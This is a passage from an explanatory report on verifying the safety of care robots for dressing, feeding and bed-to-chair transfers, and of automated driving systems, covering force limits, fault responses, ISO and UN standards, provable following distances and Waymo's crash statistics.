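Hao and colleagues estimated the force from the torques in the robot's joints and smoothed the noisy readings, which added delay. Their network issued a command only about once a second, so a springy low-level controller had to absorb any pull between commands. Stopping the robot doesn't free a person's arm that is stuck in a sleeve. The gripper should let go of the cloth, and testers need to check that it does so when the cloth is pulled tight.

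The study also compared the network with an older method that works like a safety layer, predicting the force of each proposed movement and discarding those above a limit. In simulations with moving arms, the older controller covered 37% of the upper arm with this filter and 36% without it, while the new network covered 64%. Hao and colleagues explain that the forces are hard to predict when the arm may move unexpectedly. These figures measure coverage, so they don't show which controller was gentlest, but they are a reason to distrust safety layers that rely on predicted cloth forces.

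*Dressing in Motion* (2026) describes a newer learned controller that adapts to how seated participants move, for example while they use a phone. It outperformed the alternatives on dressing progress and comfort. Its safety thresholds were much higher, at 120 newtons for force on the tool and 20 kg·m/s for momentum. An arm with an effective mass of 12 kilograms reaches that momentum at 1.7 metres per second, about three times the factory limit for contact with the chest. The force threshold is almost twice the factory limit for the face, and a gripper that pulls a sleeve up to the shoulder comes close to the face. These thresholds may have been only a last resort. Still, the two studies' force thresholds differ by a factor of almost seven, which suggests that researchers have no agreed limit for dressing.

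For feeding, *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes an arm that yields to contact near the mouth and makes an emergency stop above a force threshold. Five people tried it, and five tried a meal-preparation task. They rated how safe and appropriate the robot's behaviour seemed, which is useful for design but doesn't measure risk. Even if nobody came to harm, five people are so few that a fault could affect up to 45% of similar users:

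1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

The experimenters rightly didn't let participants try the version without safety constraints when the robot used sharp tools, so the ratings can't show how much the constraints helped with knives.

Limiting a feeding robot's force doesn't prevent choking, because the robot can gently deliver food to someone who hasn't swallowed the last bite. A suitable property to verify is that the robot delivers no bite until the person has swallowed and opened their mouth again. A network would probably have to recognise both from camera images, and it will make mistakes. Waiting is safe in this task, so engineers can set the network to wait whenever its confidence is low and measure only how often it wrongly proceeds.

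### A bed-to-chair transfer that goes wrong

Between 2006 and 2015, several Japanese robots lifted people from a bed to a chair, but a caregiver had to help with steps such as lifting the legs. In November 2026, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported in *Into My Arms* what they believe is the first such transfer by a humanoid without human help. The robot, AIREC, which has 35 joints and a wheeled base, moved a medical mannequin into a wheelchair. Its network learned the task entirely in simulation, in about an hour on one graphics card.

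This result is impressive but still far from use with people. In the physical test, the mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, and the researchers replayed motions recorded in simulation, so the network didn't react to anything during the transfer. The same motion sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In simulation, the network did react, and it coped with bodies of 11 to 33 kilograms and random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons on the chest. It learned to hold the person more tightly, which prevents slipping but could hurt someone with brittle ribs. The pushes also don't reproduce the way a real spasm stiffens the body and changes its shape. Miller and colleagues consider touch sensors over the robot's whole body essential for the next version.

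The motors are also too weak for an adult. According to the researchers, holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre away requires about 375 newton metres from each shoulder, including the weight of the robot's own 25-kilogram arm. The motors' rating is 220. The higher figure apparently assumes that one arm carries the whole person:

one arm carries everything: (50 + 25) × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 368 N m  
both arms share the load: (25 + 25) × 9.8 × 0.5 = 245 N m

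Engineers should design for the first case, because a person who twists or slips can shift their whole weight onto one arm.

Miller and colleagues also trained comparison networks without their additional guidance, and the results show why a reward can't replace a safety property. On a longer route, only one of five networks succeeded. Of the other four, one carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person into the air and one flipped the person over.

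If the network crashes, the camera fails, the power goes off or the person has a spasm during a transfer, the right response depends on how far the transfer has got.

| Stage | What the robot must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Arms approach the person in bed | Stop, and let anyone push the arms away |
| Arms under the body, weight still on the mattress | Refrain from lifting and relax its grip, so that a helper can free the person without power |
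| Person just above the bed | Lower them back onto the mattress slowly |
| Person between bed and chair | Slow down gently, keep its balance and carry them to the nearer support |
| Person above the chair | Lower them if the chair is in place with its brakes on, otherwise return to the bed |
| Person seated, arms still around them | Support the upper body until they sit securely, then withdraw |

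If the arms go limp when the person is 20 centimetres above the mattress, the person lands after 0.2 seconds at 2 metres per second. The joints therefore need brakes that engage without power. To lower the person afterwards, the robot needs a backup battery or a mechanism that a helper can operate by hand.

Between bed and chair, an abrupt stop can tip the robot over. AIREC's software halts the motion when the point where the floor's push effectively acts leaves the area under the base. Suppose a 150-kilogram robot carries a 50-kilogram person half a metre in front of it. Their common centre of gravity moves forward by 50 × 0.5 / 200 = 0.125 metres. If it is 0.9 metres above the floor and the base extends 0.25 metres forward, the strongest safe braking is:

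*a* = (0.25 − 0.125) × 9.8 / 0.9 ≈ 1.4 m/s²

Braking at 3 metres per second squared would topple the robot onto the person. Gentler braking still stops it from 0.5 metres per second in only 9 centimetres.

Holding the person until help arrives isn't harmless either. If 50 kilograms rest on 400 square centimetres of the robot's arms, the average pressure is:

50 × 9.8 / 0.04 ≈ 12 kPa

A cuff at that pressure can already hurt people with chronic pain. If nobody else is at home, help may take hours, so the robot must be able to complete or reverse the transfer by itself. Engineers can write this as a property:

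G ( fault while lifted → F[0, 15 s] person rests on bed or chair )

They should add that the arms never release the person in the air and never lower them faster than, say, 0.1 metres per second.

The property can hold after a network failure only if a separate controller lowers the person. If the cameras have failed too, this controller has to rely on the last known positions of the bed and chair, and on force sensors to detect when the bed or chair takes the person's weight. The chair may also move. Miller and colleagues fixed it in place in simulation, which hid contact forces that would have tipped a real wheelchair.

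Testing every case takes a long time because five kinds of fault and six stages make 30 combinations. A claim of at most 5% failures for each combination would take 59 successful mannequin transfers, or 1,770 in total. The logic that selects the response has few states, so engineers can prove it correct and use the tests for the physical movements. A care home that needs help only with transfers could instead buy a sling hoist, whose safety is easier to verify because a person in a sling stays suspended when the motor stops. Miller and colleagues argue for a humanoid because the same robot could do many care tasks and accompany people beyond the bedside.

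### ISO 13482 and its revision

The main standard for these robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which names three types: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carrier robots. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* gives examples such as fetching drinks, helping someone out of bed or into their clothes, and transporting people around the home. Some of the guide's advice is close to a checkable property. For instance, a person carrier should make sure the passenger is correctly seated before it moves.

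The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 gives requirements for reducing risks to an acceptable level, but notes that complete, internationally recognised pain and injury limits for collisions didn't exist at the time. A companion report, BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1*, contains test methods for physical hazards, endurance, static stability and the reliability of autonomous decisions. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their parameters from its own risk assessment, and may use other tests instead. Two similar robots can therefore comply after quite different tests, and the manufacturer probably won't test for a hazard missing from its assessment. Buyers should ask which tests the manufacturer ran and what kind of user the test dummies represented.

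The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), went to a vote that year and also covers service robots at work. It has sections on power failure, autonomous decisions, physical contact and moving a robot in an emergency. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits, so engineers still have to specify the body part, the force and the duration. It also warns designers to consider whether standard figures, such as those for how fast people approach a machine, suit elderly people and children.

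The draft drops the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. ISO 10218-1:2025, the standard for industrial arms, also excludes lifting and transporting people. There may therefore be no specific limits in either standard for a robot that carries residents in its arms. Its manufacturer would have to rely on a general risk assessment, or on the rules for medical devices if they apply.

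In June 2026, ISO still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting formal approval. ISO doesn't appear to have published it since, although *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar by the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition.

EU law will add a requirement that is difficult to meet in homes. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from a committee of Ireland's standards body, explains that the Machinery Regulation provides for a person to supervise autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Many residents couldn't do this, so a remote control centre would probably have to. During a transfer, the centre's stop command should trigger the response for the current stage rather than simply freeze the robot.

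### When the robot becomes a medical device

Both versions of ISO 13482 exclude medical devices. In the EU, a machine is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it, for example, to treat a disease or compensate for a disability. An arm that brings drinks to anyone in the household is a service robot, but the same arm is probably a medical device if the manufacturer sells it for feeding people with paralysis.

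The line is less clear for dressing and getting out of bed, which BSI's guide treats as ordinary personal care although many people need this help because of a disability. The 2024 draft also applies to robots with several purposes if at least one is within its scope. A household humanoid with a feeding function might therefore have to meet both sets of rules. The medical route requires clinical evidence, but physical hazards such as a sharp fork are the same under either route, so engineers should verify the physical properties to the same standard.

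### The dispute over the revision

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the revised standard misses the hardest problem, which is that a robot changes how people behave and their behaviour then changes what the robot does. Lee says that the standard acknowledges some of these hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them, and that nobody enforces the standard.

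The first part of this criticism is largely convincing. The 2024 draft includes verification of autonomous decisions and of how people become aware of the robot, and it sets binding performance requirements for safety functions, but these concern the robot's behaviour at a given moment more than the habits people develop around it. The lack of enforcement is a matter for lawmakers, since ISO can't enforce its standards. Loughborough University makes the same point about the UK, which has no clear framework for care robots in homes, and calls for a dedicated regulator and regular tests in varied homes.

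Lee also objects that older adults, who are often the main intended users, aren't systematically represented in the working groups. The Irish committee's 27 member organisations include robot manufacturers, universities and public agencies, but no group for older people or carers. This is weak evidence that the international working group has the same gap, because the Irish committee mainly deals with industrial robots. ISO's committee doesn't appear to have replied to Lee publicly.

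Engineers can turn at least some of these hazards into properties. Suppose older people get used to a fetching robot and begin to lean on it when they stand up, although nobody designed it as a walking aid. A suitable property is that the robot neither rolls away nor tips over when an 80-kilogram person puts half their weight on it, which is about 390 newtons. Testers can check this in an afternoon with weights, but they might not think of it until they have watched older people live with the robot for a few weeks.

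## Verifying automated driving systems

An automated car that fails can injure anyone on the road, including pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part, whereas a care robot that fails can injure only the people in one home. The car also moves much faster than a robot arm. If low sun blinds its cameras for one second at 30 metres per second, it travels 30 metres without a usable picture of the road.

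### What driving changes

A car cannot reach a safe state immediately. Braking from 30 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres, and a car stopped in a fast lane endangers the traffic behind it. Pulling over takes even longer. The brakes, steering, power supply and at least one computer must therefore keep working after a fault, whereas a robot arm on a bench usually needs only its brakes.

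A car that stops and stays in a narrow street may protect its passengers but delay an ambulance. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US regulator NHTSA, called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. Engineers need to verify a separate property for this case, for example that a rescue crew can get the car out of the way within a minute.

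Public roads also vary more than factory cells. According to Claims Journal, Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway operations after some of them drove through construction zones at speed. Construction zones are easy to identify as a hazard in advance, but recognising every arrangement of cones, signs and temporary lanes is hard.

The networks that interpret camera images are far too large for current proof tools, as they are in camera-guided robot arms. Engineers can still prove a rule about the car's motion, enforce it on every planned path, and test separately whether the sensors detect what the rule depends on.

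### A provable following distance

The best-known set of such rules is responsibility-sensitive safety, from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the legal duty to take reasonable care and express five common-sense rules as mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

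For the first rule, they assume that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate that it can always achieve. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, *v*₂ the speed of the car in front, *ρ* the response time and *a* the highest acceleration during that time. The car behind brakes at *b* or harder, and the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, any gap is enough.

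Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the response takes 0.5 seconds. The car behind may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and brakes at 4 or more, while the car in front brakes at 8 at most:

*d* = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 21.5² / 8 − 20² / 16  
*d* ≈ 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Required gap (m) |
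|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 |
| Car behind always brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 14 |
| Car in front may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 |
| Car in front may stop dead | 68 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the last assumption because traffic could hardly flow under it. But a value that lets traffic flow can be wrong. If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared and the gap is only 43 metres, the car behind can hit it at about 6 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. That makes sense, because a manufacturer that assumes gentle braking gets a car that keeps up better in traffic, while people in other cars bear part of the risk.

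The proof works by induction, like the one for a robot arm that always has a verified way to stop. As long as the gap is safe, no collision is possible. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has just enough room to respond and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The result has no time limit, unlike the cruise-control proof, which covers five seconds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the rule for cars in the same lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and continuous motion. It also derives Python code from the verified model in a way that preserves the proof.

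The rules guarantee only that the car doesn't cause a crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't avoid a crash if a neighbouring car swerves into it. There would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, but many people on the road don't follow them.

The formula also uses the true gap. If the sensors miss the car in front, the rule imposes no limit, and the proof still holds on paper. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose two independent sensing systems, so that a dangerous error requires both to fail. They aim for one death per billion hours and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. The zero-failure formula gives a similar result. If each system makes no dangerous error in 100,000 hours, its bound is 3 in 100,000 per hour, and the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

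(3/100,000)² ≈ 1 in a billion

As with two sensors on an arm, this multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. Fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and the recordings may contain little fog.

### End-to-end networks and modular designs

Checking the following-distance rule requires the gap between the two cars and both their speeds as numbers. A modular driving system already calculates these. Some of its networks detect and track road users, others predict where they will go, and a planner chooses a path that a checker can compare with the rule. An end-to-end network, like the one Tesla describes, turns camera images directly into a path or commands, and it may never calculate the distance to the car in front.

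End-to-end training has an advantage because it adjusts the whole chain to drive well and avoids hand-designed interfaces that discard useful information, as Uber's did in Tempe. A modular system can also fail even when each module passes its own test, for example because testers gave the planner better position data than it gets on the road.

Faults are harder to trace and correct in an end-to-end network than in a modular system. Suppose a car brakes late for a cyclist. In a modular system, engineers can see from the log whether the detector missed the cyclist or the planner reacted too slowly. If it was the detector, they can retrain it and test it on recorded images. In an end-to-end network, they have to retrain the part that also decides how the car behaves at every junction, and then retest all of that behaviour.

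Developers can combine the two approaches. In January 2026 Nvidia described software for Mercedes-Benz in which an end-to-end network drives while a conventional system runs in parallel as a safeguard. Waymo also uses large networks, but has them output objects and road layout explicitly so that a separate layer can check the planned path. Such a layer can enforce the following-distance rule if it has reliable perception of its own.

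False alarms are a problem for these layers. China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). If each drove ten hours a day and its safety layer detected an obstacle that wasn't there once in 1,000 hours, the fleet would brake hard for no reason about 80 times a day. It is safer to start braking gently at once and brake harder if the sensors confirm the obstacle than to delay braking, as Uber did.

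### Four standards and one safety case

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian because a cable breaks, the sun blinds a working camera, or the training images contained few wheelchair users. Four standards together cover these causes, with some overlap.

| Standard | Subject | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error deletes a detected pedestrian |
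| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault, because the design has limits or people misuse it | Low sun blinds a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors that come from machine learning and its data | The training images contain few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | Completeness of the safety argument for the whole vehicle | Nobody is responsible for cleaning the camera |

ISO 26262, the oldest of the four standards, grades hazards by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. Without a driver, nobody in the car can correct a fault, so many hazards need a higher grade. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can satisfy this standard and still crash because its software makes a bad decision. In 2017 no standard covered such decisions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, partly covers them by requiring developers to search for situations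 in which a fault-free system is dangerous.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the selection of training data and the evidence that a neural network is good enough for its task. UL 4600 provides criteria for checking whether the manufacturer's safety argument has gaps, including in maintenance and the treatment of other road users, but doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

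A safety case brings all this evidence together. It is a structured argument that starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of these with evidence. For a robotaxi in one city, the main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk on streets with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Part of the argument could look like this:

- The car never plans a path that violates the following-distance rule. **Evidence:** a proof about the safety layer.
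- The sensors detect vehicles ahead reliably enough. **Evidence:** recorded drives compared with independent measurements.
- The brakes always achieve 4 metres per second squared. **Evidence:** track tests with worn tyres and a full load, on the slipperiest permitted surface.
- The car notices when it leaves these conditions and reaches a safe state. **Evidence:** fault injection, in which testers deliberately disable components.

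Writing the argument down shows how much the main claim depends on each piece of evidence. If wet leaves reduce braking to 3 metres per second squared, the required gap at 20 metres per second rises from 43 to 62 metres, and a car that keeps only 43 can hit the stationary car in front at about 11 metres per second. The main claim would then be false for that street, even though the proof about the safety layer would still be correct.

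The manufacturer writes the safety case and has an interest in a favourable result, so an independent assessor should check it for missing hazards as well as errors in the evidence. The assessor also has to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk, because none of the four standards gives an acceptable crash rate.

### Who approves the car

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted on the same requirements under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement, according to The Straits Times.

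The first version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the member countries on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object. That many objections are unlikely, since the vote was unanimous.

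*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the safety case is central to the new rules. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, a precisely defined operating domain, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After deployment, they must monitor the cars and report safety-relevant events, and each car must store data for investigators. The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical limit on risk.

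The draft global regulation requires automated driving systems to match a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or on the phone. The rules are also technology-neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir points out in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). An end-to-end network therefore has to meet the same requirements as a modular system, although its manufacturer may find it harder to show that it does.

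Safety verification depends heavily on the authority that grants the first approval. Britain told Switzerland that authorities that merely accept another country's approval don't need the competencies listed in the UN regulation, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This makes sense under mutual recognition, but manufacturers could then choose the least demanding authority. Common guidance would reduce this risk, but it was still a draft in September 2026, with a vote expected in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first assessors may therefore have to start without it.

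| Place | Before deployment | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority assesses and approves the vehicle type | Own rules since 2022; UN regulation due in January 2027 |
| Britain | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses operators of driverless services | Act passed in 2024; full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | Authorities approve vehicles and local trials | Mandatory national standard in preparation |
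| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself; some states require permits | No federal test of automated driving |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. Until the full system starts, the government can permit pilots of driverless passenger services.

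China's standard will contain more detailed technical requirements than the UN text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will cover Level 3, where a person must take over when alerted, and Level 4, where the car needs no driver within its operating domain. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) adds that the drafting was complete in June, that the text was in the approval procedure, and that it includes standardised test scenarios. Developers may tune their software to pass these scenarios, as with any scenario library.

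In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which do not test how an automated system drives. According to the rulemaking entry at the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and test them with objective, repeatable methods. The agency scheduled a first request for comments for October 2026 and aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

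Other US decisions concern equipment. In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car (Reason, *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race*, 2026). NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles. A further proposal, from October, covers equipment for vehicles that only an automated system can drive (Carter, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, 2026). These changes don't establish whether the software brakes in time, though they may be reasonable, since a pedal is useless without a driver.

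American support for the UN rules doesn't make them US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a national process and must give notice if it can't adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it, partly because US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

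The American approach would give manufacturers a clear result but could cover only the situations that someone has turned into a test. A safety case can cover everything in the operating domain but relies on an assessor's judgement. A regulator could reduce both weaknesses by requiring a safety case and adding tests that the manufacturer hasn't seen.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo has by far the most data on cars without a driver. Its own figures through June 2026 cover about 271 million miles in five areas. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the difference as a percentage and as a number of crashes, which is enough to calculate the totals:

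Waymo's serious crashes = 55/0.95 − 55 ≈ 3

| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | about 435 | about 78 |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the count. The 95% upper bound for three events is 7.75, or 13% of the expected 58, so the reduction is at least 87% if the human benchmark is right. This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than average human drivers where they operate.

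The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault and, according to Waymo (2026), uses human drivers in the same areas and period. A national benchmark would be misleading because it includes long stretches of empty highway where robotaxis never drive. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

The main weakness is that Waymo collects the data, chooses the benchmarks and publishes the result. Its staff also wrote the earlier comparisons that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

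Insurance claims are a partial check because they don't depend on Waymo's crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of new cars with modern assistance systems, so better brakes and sensors in ordinary cars explain little of the difference. Waymo did this study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent either.

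*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. This requires no mileage data, and the study includes every company that reports to NHTSA. If driverless cars avoid intersection crashes especially well, these should make up a smaller share of their crashes. The study's results agree in direction with Waymo's. But the comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall.

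Independent studies of this kind depend on the crash reports that NHTSA requires. The agency is renewing the requirement with shorter reports, and it says the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Dropping trivial incidents would do little harm, but if the shorter reports omit details of how a crash happened, outsiders will find it harder to check the companies' own analyses.

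Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, whereas the UN and British rules refer to competent and careful ones. Even if careful drivers had only half as many serious crashes as average drivers, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower than theirs. The human benchmarks are also for surface streets, according to an older version of Waymo's data page, so the figures are weak evidence about freeways, where the company had to suspend operations.

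The total is also weak evidence about any single new city. Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. At the average benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1.8 serious crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo had none, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 3/1.8, or about 1.7 times the human rate. To verify safety in Atlanta alone, a company would need either more miles or a good reason to expect the same performance as in Phoenix.

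The evidence on deaths is weaker still. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. That distance is close to the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that a system matches human drivers, but the record includes deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit several stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

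Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that rarely leads to a crash. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, but usually no child was in the road, so the company's overall injury rate remained low. Regulators therefore need to count such violations separately. None of these results apply to other companies, whose cars use different sensors and software and have driven far fewer miles without anyone at the wheel.

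### Evidence for the next software version

The 271 million miles cover many versions of the software. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in the following six months, or 16.8 million a month. If the company released a major new version every month and assessed each on its own record, it would have only one month of driving to judge each version. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 3.6 serious crashes and 27 airbag crashes at the rates in Waymo's comparison.

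| Result for the new version in one month | 95% upper bound, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| No serious crash | 83% |
| One serious crash | 132% |
| Five airbag crashes | 39% |

A single serious crash, even one that another driver caused, would leave the comparison inconclusive. Airbag crashes are frequent enough for a useful comparison within a month, but a version could have fewer of them and still be more dangerous to pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian triggers airbags less reliably than hitting another car. All these results arrive after the release, when the public has already been exposed to the risk.

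A small correction to the planning software leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so the old mileage can still count as evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go too far when they argue that any change makes it worthless. Zhao and colleagues' method gives partial credit to the old version. With this method, Waymo's fleet could collect the extra miles in about five weeks if assessors are 99% sure that an update is no worse, and in ten months if they are only 80% sure. The old mileage therefore helps only if other evidence already shows that the update is safe.

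Simulation can supply some of that evidence, for example by running the new version through recorded drives. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict the old version's crash rate correctly and still get the new version's wrong. For example, the new version might hesitate at junctions in a way that confuses human drivers. If the old version never did this, the recordings contain no human reactions to it, and nobody has checked whether the simulated drivers react realistically.

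UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved characteristic of the vehicle and, if it does, to involve the approval authority. In the United States, a manufacturer can generally release an update without prior federal approval, but NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect. A recall corrects a fault across the whole fleet quickly, but usually only after the fault has appeared on public roads.

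Companies can limit the exposure by first installing a new version on a few cars. With 5% of Waymo's fleet, a month's trial would cover about 840,000 miles, in which the current version would have 0.24 airbag crashes on average. A version ten times worse would have 2.4, and the chance of seeing none would still be:

e^(−2.4) ≈ 9%

A smaller deterioration would probably go unnoticed, so engineers also need to count more frequent events during the trial, such as hard braking, traffic violations and interventions by the safety layer. These counts help them decide whether to stop the trial, as long as they set the limits before it begins.
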